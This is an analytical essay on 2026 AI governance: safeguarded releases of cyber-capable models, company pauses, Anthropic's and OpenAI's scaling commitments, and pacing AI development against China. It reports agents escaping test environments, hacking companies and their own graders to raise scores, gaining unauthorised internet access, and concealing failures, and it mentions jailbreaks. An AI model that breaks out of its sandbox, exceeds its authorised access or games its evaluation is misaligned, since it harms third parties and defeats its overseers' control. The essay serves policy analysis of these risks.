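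### Selling the model without its most dangerous ability

By August the public could use four closed models that had completed AISI's network attack, the best of them in seven runs out of ten. Their developers relied on safeguards that block harmful requests, rather than keeping the models private. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said was its first model to reach the critical level for cyber ability under its own safety rules. Astra's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers its full cyber abilities. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for versions of its best models with fewer blocks.

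This costs a developer much less than withholding the whole model, so a company under commercial pressure is more likely to do it, but it also protects less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that get round a model's safeguards, in models by Google and xAI. A company that runs its own model can at least repair a safeguard that fails, whereas people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

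Restricted access also leaves out defenders who aren't on the list. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive concludes that open models can stop millions of attacks, but a critic quoted in the same article considers this overstated.

In December AISI published results for Astra on a harder test, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successor usually needed about 15 hours and $168. The result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company, because no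 one was watching the network for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027. Defenders who spent 2026 preparing for Mythos now have a second period to prepare, but patching known flaws won't be enough this time because Astra worked out new techniques as it went. The centre advises organisations to install patches within hours, take systems off the internet where possible, and review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. It thinks the newest models may already be able to break into some British company networks by themselves.

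### Biological weapons

Dario Amodei expects biological risks to follow the cyber ones soon. But software is unusually well suited to a buffer, because the model that finds a flaw can often help write the patch, a computer can test the patch in minutes, and copying it to a million machines costs almost nothing.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, about 18 times as long as the buffer that Mythos Preview provided. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which governments hurried through under emergency rules, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in the United States. Amodei wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, which might also help with defence against pandemics, but he complains that legislation takes years.

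Toner, who says she isn't an expert in the field, suggests defences that don't depend on a new drug, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. Governments can do all of this without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose, and they can start before any model is dangerous. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already warned that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats, so she thought the buffer for that ability had begun. A buffer that starts with a warning like this can be much longer than the time it takes open-weight models to match closed ones.

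The bigger difference between software and biological defences is how much harm an attacker can do when the defences are incomplete. If defenders fix 90% of the important flaws in the world's software, criminals will do less damage with the rest, and most victims can restore their systems. But if 90% of DNA orders are screened, an attacker still needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Toner accepts that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. So withholding a model for a few months could help with biological weapons, but mainly if governments had already built most of the defences.

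### Loss of control

Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

A limited release also works better against misuse than against loss of control. Criminals who download a model are using something months behind the best, so defenders have the stronger tool. A loss of control could begin with the strongest model, the one defenders would be using. Experts could also check each flaw that Mythos Preview reported, but nobody can yet check in the same way whether a method for aligning a superintelligence will work.

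The incidents so far fit this pattern. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that at least 20 studies had documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by Chinese AI agents. But there was no evidence that any of the agents had escaped its operators' control by itself, as agents at American companies had.

Better security would still help against a misaligned AI, because an escaped model would have fewer computers to take over and more trouble copying its weights elsewhere. This is part of what Karnofsky hoped a careful leader would do with safe systems, and the work on Firefox shows that it's possible. If a less careful developer later built a misaligned model about as capable as Mythos Preview, that model would have fewer ways to spread than it would have had in April.

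That protection lasts only while the rival's model is no better than the one that did the hardening. AISI's protected network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in every run but never stopped Astra. A careless developer that reached the level of Mythos Preview would probably go on to build something stronger, so the leader would have to harden the world's computers again at each new level and stay far enough ahead to finish each time.

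## Company promises to pause and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic lost sales but no research time by withholding Claude Mythos Preview. AI companies have also made various promises to stop competing or to stop training more capable models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their work.

### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

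Carlsmith would call this dropping out of the race, except that the company dropping out also helps the leader. Suppose a careful company is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI joins it, the careful company gains OpenAI's researchers and chips and has eight months for safety work instead of two.

But OpenAI alone decides when the promise applies. It would have to judge that a rival has the right values, takes safety seriously and is more likely than not to succeed soon, and people who know the field disagree about all three. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, describes a case that shows how hard it would be to agree on values. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed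 its own deal with the Department of War.

OpenAI mentioned the promise again in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the ways it had tried to keep its own incentives under control. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside. Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer do so, which goes slightly further than the evidence, because the charter was still on the company's website in June. The new principles contain a weaker commitment. OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it can do that while still competing. In *Our principles*, it also promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change.

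### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise the promise applied whatever competitors did, even if a pause lasted longer than Anthropic's lead.

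OpenAI and Google DeepMind made more conditional promises. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

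Conditions like these make some sense in a stag hunt, but they let a company lower its standards when a rival is careless without requiring it to raise them when a rival is careful. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could release all the others from their promises.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its stricter promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, but if it had such a lead it would still delay a model it considered dangerous enough.

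Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company argued that the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and that careful developers would no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gives a numerical version of this argument. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds very advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then it looks unwise for Anthropic to stop alone.

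The example leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects the race. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance by more than seven percentage points, Anthropic would do better to stop. People who accept the 80% and 60% can therefore still disagree about the policy.

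In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead helps Anthropic influence other companies but also speeds up the field. He wants competitors to copy Anthropic's precautions to attract employees and customers, who he says prefer careful companies. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made the difference, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this works, it helps with the less careful developers who arrive when the lead ends. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that adopted them.

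Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried in Time that without a fixed line in the new policy, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's answer was to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. These could show outsiders if the company was falling behind on safety, but they wouldn't oblige it to stop.

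A lot also depends on what Anthropic considers a significant lead. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic would almost never have to delay anything if it counted only a lead of a year or more as significant. Qian found people in Washington just as vague about the American lead over China.

Both companies have since made promises that don't depend on rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Each promise takes effect only if the company's leaders reach a conclusion that would end much of its business. Amodei doesn't describe the evidence that would convince him. OpenAI suggests requiring companies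 to show that they can still monitor their models before passing a first capability threshold, but it doesn't say where that threshold should be.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused about six months after Anthropic's February decision, which the newsletter Transformer had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

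OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more limited pause than Altman's remark suggests. For two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 that month. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause didn't keep its next big product off the market for long.

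The September pause was broader. OpenAI writes that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Business Standard reports that it did so because an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI hasn't published an end date, though it wrote about the pause in the past tense on 30 November. RogerDearnaley guesses that safety problems slowed the company by about six weeks that autumn.

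OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reports Google's claim that the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. By December OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested, so the company had fallen behind on releases but was still competing.

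A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has ordinary business reasons to stop. It may face lawsuits and investigations, and it can't rule out another break-in the next day. The pauses that followed break-ins are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a warning that only its own staff had seen. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had the model.

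OpenAI now wants to avoid making such decisions alone. On 11 September, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Altman told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. In its November essay, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Better information would probably make this race safer, since OpenAI wants to know whether rivals are also being careful, though it doesn't have that effect in every race.

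### Anthropic's pauses and delays

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, according to KTVU. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic says it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released Opus 5.5 three weeks after publishing this.

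Anthropic's longest delays have been to releases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by a software developer, cites an October message in which Amodei said that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during the delay.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, weren't good enough for those models. It had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on both measures but confuses them with the six-week delay, which concerns the pretraining of a later model. Neither measure has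 a published end date. The release pause is also limited, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the pause.

#### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January is the clearest example in 2026 of a leading company slowing down as a precaution, since Amodei says no incident caused it. But the delay followed a summer of break-ins by its own and its rivals' models, and it is hard to know whether the company would have done the same without them.

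Anthropic used the time partly to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company first moved dozens of staff to safety and security work, and that the number was growing to well over a hundred. Anthropic also replaced some outside software with its own and reviewed its training data to improve alignment.

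According to the SemiAnalysis projection that Qian cites, pretraining now uses only a small part of Anthropic's computing power. Delaying it therefore leaves most of the company's chips free for other work, including making existing models more capable. The delay still postpones the next generation, because a company can't post-train a base model that doesn't exist yet, but it slows Anthropic less than a six-week halt to all training would.

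#### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

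The rule slows research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the rule delays them by just over two days. If the new model would double their speed, the delay is seven days. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when Anthropic most needs time to examine it.

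METR studied Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches reports that the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. That speed-up built up over several models, so a single new model probably contributes much less than a doubling, and the delay from the rule is probably closer to two days than seven.

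### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

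Anthropic gave better evidence in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. As Tech Trenches itself points out, a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But the prospectus doesn't show that the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

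Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to product launches and fundraising, and suspects that they are partly advertising, though it admits having no proof. The prospectus described the delay as a risk to investors, and five weeks later Amodei's essay described it as an example of responsible behaviour, but both descriptions can be true.

Anthropic has been a public company only since 19 November, so the delay is an early test of Karnofsky's worry that shareholders would object if a company held back for safety. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise may not show approval, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as the company joined a major set of stock indexes, and investors could have known about the delay for weeks. Anthropic had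 also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and cost revenue, which should make it harder for them to complain later.

The 14-day rule is harder to verify than the delay because someone has to decide whether each experiment improves safety or capabilities, and many do both. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei assigns no one to check which projects used a new model during the waiting period. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture could do this, since they are now inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. If Anthropic asked them to inspect the records and publish their findings, competitors would have some reason to believe that the company was following its own rule.

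OpenAI has tried to give competitors something to check by publishing its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI thinks it could become a shared measure for setting thresholds. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures also come from OpenAI's private code, so nobody else can confirm them.

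### Weeks of delay and the months needed

The pauses are evidence about whether a leader would use its lead to work on safety, as the careful leader's strategy requires. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 saying that no company could slow down alone. The pauses show that a company can, at least for a few weeks. The table lists what each company stopped.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Limits |
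|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Mainly reinforcement learning before release |
| OpenAI, September | A model gained unauthorised internet access | Unpublished | Only the most capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Release shelved | One model |
| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Only higher-risk environments and outside cyber tests |
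| Anthropic, November | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Only large-scale pretraining |
| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Each new frontier model | 14 days | Safety work exempt |

The length of Anthropic's six-week pause fits Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company uses some of a lead of two to nine months. But Greenblatt's company uses its lead mainly when AI is close to being dangerous. Amodei says that today's models can't yet build their successors without people, though they may be able to soon. Clymer would have a company save its lead until AI systems can do most of the safety research, and by that standard Anthropic paused too early.

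That objection is weaker for the security work, which a company has to finish before it trains a dangerous model. But estimates such as Kokotajlo's, that the work will probably take more than a year, are about alignment, and Anthropic spent only part of its six weeks on that. The prospectus gave only the protection of weights as the reason for the delay, while Amodei gave both security and alignment. Even six full weeks of alignment work would be less than an eighth of a year.

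Repeated delays could soon use up a company's lead. If Anthropic waited six weeks before each of the next three generations of models, it would wait about four months in all. With a lead of two or three months, it would be behind by the end of the second or third delay, unless it regained ground between delays or its rivals waited too.

OpenAI paused in September 2026 and shelved a model, and Anthropic postponed pretraining from November. They had not agreed to do this, but because both slowed down within a few months of each other, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. Both lost ground to Google, which disclosed on 18 September that its own model had hacked three companies in May, and then released its four Gemini 4 models.

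## Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead over China

Dario Amodei now wants the leading American companies to slow down together, under common rules, for as long as their lead over China allows. As recently as January 2026, he called a substantial slowdown untenable.

### From a winning coalition to a buffer

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly about the good that powerful AI could do, but one part concerns the race with China. He wanted a coalition of democracies to follow an "entente strategy" of securing its chip supply, building AI quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He wanted the lead in order to win, and didn't propose that the coalition slow down once it was ahead.

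Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody could win such a race, because researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called it a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes. He proposed that the United States and China each set binding safety standards for their own companies. These would stop anyone from building AGI without first showing that they could control it. Each government would do this in its own interest and then press other countries to follow. Companies could still build "tool AI", systems for particular purposes that stay under human control.

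Tegmark's race resembles the suicide race in Grace's table. With her made-up payoffs, though, each side does better by building if the chance of disaster is only 20%. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Tegmark is therefore about how likely people are to lose control. Tegmark's proposal also depends on both governments believing in the danger, because a government that expects to control its AI has no selfish reason to stop.

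By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was writing mainly about risks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He still rejected a general slowdown. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he considered China the country most likely to overtake the United States. But he thought export controls could hold China back for a few years, and that the democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully. At that point he expected development to slow only slightly.

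### The letter of July 2026

In late July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition kept each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about when a slowdown would be necessary could all sign.

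Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. By one count based on LinkedIn employee numbers, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These are small minorities, but they include many of the most senior researchers, so the letter is better evidence of what those researchers fear than of what most employees think.

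Nate Soares thought the signatories had played down the danger. They began by saying that AI could create a better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers praising a new bridge for improving commutes while still arguing about whether it will collapse. He also complained that the extra time was partly for security measures and better oversight, which he thinks would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the vague wording, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

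### The three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for wanting to slow down after all. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that in six to twelve months a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

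The evidence for his first reason is mixed. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own figures for its Mythos models suggest a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August. The attack is stronger evidence because METR investigated it. It shows that current agents can be badly misaligned, but not how fast they will improve.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when Tegmark's institute organised an open letter calling for a pause. Models then couldn't deceive anyone or carry out an attack, and studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to study.

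The plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
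3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting in independent evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman then promised to do the same at OpenAI. This step doesn't slow anybody down, but without it companies would have little reason to believe that their competitors were keeping to the second. In the second step, competitors agree to hold back their products, which may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants government support, but the Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work on a law.

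He expects less from the third step. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement with China must either come with strong verification or be so limited that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. The two sides could start by banning certain dangerous uses, then test models for acute risks, create a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad limit on the rate of AI development much harder, because the temptation to cheat would be enormous.

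### The price of an extra year

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment. But he warns, in a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. That lead was about six or seven months in 2026.

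If American companies slow down and reach a dangerous capability a year later than they would have, while Chinese companies carry on as before, the American lead shrinks by a year. Stopping for a year has the same effect as working at half speed for two, because each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. A lead of six and a half months is only enough for half of the shorter period Amodei wants.

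A slowdown uses up less of the American lead if Chinese companies slow down as well, even unwillingly. The table shows how much of the American delay they would have to share for the lead to last exactly as long as the slowdown. For instance, if they had to share 50% of a twelve-month delay, they would be delayed by six months. The first row uses the estimate in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the lead is only two to three months.

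| Lead when the slowdown begins | Share needed for an extra year | Share needed for two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Asia Society) | 79% | 90% |
| 6.5 months (public models) | 46% | 73% |
| 8.5 months (with unreleased models) | 29% | 65% |
| 12 months (Anthropic's lower estimate with tighter controls) | 0% | 50% |
| 24 months (Anthropic's upper estimate) | 0% | 0% |

The lowest estimate is the least convincing, because Asia Society supports its wider argument with the popularity of Chinese models among developers, which depends on price as much as on ability. But every row assumes that the Americans are willing to use up their whole lead, while Amodei wants to keep it "as large as possible" so that the democracies have room to slow down.

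It is hard to use a lead while keeping it large, because a country that has used half its lead for safety work has only the other half left to deter China or to bargain with. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want a longer American lead both to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen America's position in negotiations, but the same months can't fully serve both purposes. A reader of their earlier article asked how they could want the United States to extend its lead when the point of pacing was to move effort away from ever more capable models.

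A leader can also lengthen its lead by holding the follower back instead of speeding up, and Amodei relies on this too. He wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, prevent smuggling, close off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and protect model weights from theft. This would let American companies slow down while giving up less of their lead.

These measures may work too slowly. Kumari reports that Amodei expects them to widen the lead over the next three to five years, yet fears a catastrophic swarm in six to twelve months. Export controls act slowly because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have. Measures against distillation and theft could work sooner, but they would make Chinese companies less dependent on the leader, so those companies would slow down less if the leader did.

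### A waiting period and a threshold

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can build AI safely and must not let authoritarian states build it first.

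The most specific speed limit is a waiting period like Anthropic's 14-day rule, but 60 to 90 days long. It would again delay research by less than the full wait, and the size of the delay would depend on how much the new model speeds up the work.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
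| Ten times as fast | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period alone would take a long time to provide Amodei's extra year. If each new model made research 20% faster, a 90-day wait would take about 24 generations of models to gain a year. Even if each generation made research ten times faster, it would take four to five generations. The rule is more useful for limiting runaway progress. If every model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, models that build their own successors can't go through more than about four generations a year, however clever they become.

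It would also use up little of the lead at first. Three model generations a year, each delayed by 15 days, would take about a month and a half, which American companies could spare if they all obeyed the same law. If each model made research ten times faster, the delays would grow to about eight months a year, more than the lead over China.

The capability threshold OpenAI proposed in the same month works differently, because a company could pass it only after showing that it can still monitor its models. When OpenAI endorsed the July letter, it had said only that the world might need to slow down at some point.

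Amodei's wait ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has learned to control the model, while OpenAI's threshold holds for as long as the proof takes. The threshold therefore protects better against a model that nobody understands, but it puts the American lead at greater risk. If the proof took a year, American companies would have to wait at the threshold while Chinese companies, which American law doesn't bind, caught up and passed them. A short wait fits within a lead of six or seven months, but a threshold preserves that lead only with quick progress on monitoring or China's agreement.

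Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. His objection applies most strongly to OpenAI's version, because it uses a threshold, which needs a reliable measure. Amodei's waiting period requires a simpler judgement, whether a model is new and better than the last one, but companies could still argue about which models count.

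### What Chinese companies would do

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow AI development without necessarily needing an agreement with China, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from a slower leader. ChinaTalk estimates that this kind of learning, or drafting, halves a lead of 13 to 14 months.

#### Limits on compute and methods

ChinaTalk's first scenario limits what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so companies that gave up a large share of their compute would fall back less than people might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

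As a rough check, the Institute for Progress's figures, on which ChinaTalk relies, imply that each halving of American compute shortens the American lead by 3.25 months. The table shows how much lead remains if copying always saves Chinese companies 6.5 months, and how much remains if copying always halves the lead.

| American compute for capability research | Lead without copying | Lead if copying saves 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
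|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half (8 times) | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter (4 times) | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk's conclusion holds if the companies halve their compute. It becomes doubtful if they cut it to a quarter, because the lead then depends entirely on how much copying still helps Chinese companies. That help should shrink as the gap closes, since copying can't take a follower past the leader, but Chinese companies will keep the methods they have already learned.

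The restrictions seem to reduce the lead only slightly because they delay American companies only slightly. On the same figures, halving compute delays the companies by 3.25 months and shortens their lead by the same amount. They would have to cut their compute to about a thirteenth to gain Amodei's extra year. If less compute also slowed the discovery of better algorithms, the delay would keep growing, and so would the loss of lead.

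These figures imply a limit on how much time the United States could gain by itself. If copying stayed worth 6.5 months, the lead would run out after a delay of 6.5 months. If the benefit of copying shrank in proportion to the lead, American companies could gain up to 13 months. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models gives a range of 8.5 to 15 months, which includes a delay of one year but not two.

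The effect of a limit on using AI to automate research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much American research depends on that automation. Such a limit could shrink the American lead more than a limit on compute would. Chinese companies are closest to American ones in agentic coding, the most important skill for automated research, and they could keep using their own coding models for research while American companies restricted their use.

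#### Delayed releases

In the second scenario, American companies keep improving their models but test new ones for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay. If drafting saves Chinese companies about six months, and the delay keeps new American models from them for six months, the gap between them and the best American models may hardly change, or might even widen.

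How much the lead widened would depend on what Chinese companies could do by themselves. They are about 8.5 months behind, counting unreleased American models. If they always stayed the same distance behind public models, a six-month delay would put them 14.5 months behind. But even if they relied only on their own research, they would be 13 months behind, or 16 counting unreleased models. Delaying for more than about seven months would therefore not widen the lead any further.

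mtslive makes a similar argument, that coordination between American companies could slow the public frontier and still preserve their lead, and admits that this is speculation. The most uncertain part is whether Chinese companies would stay dependent on American models. Deprived of new ones, they might put more effort into their own methods, and ChinaTalk's figure for their progress without drafting is an estimate that nobody has tested.

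They might also keep finding ways to copy American models. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, but researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions. A delayed release would block these routes only for the new model. Spies could still steal it, and employees who had used it could still talk about it.

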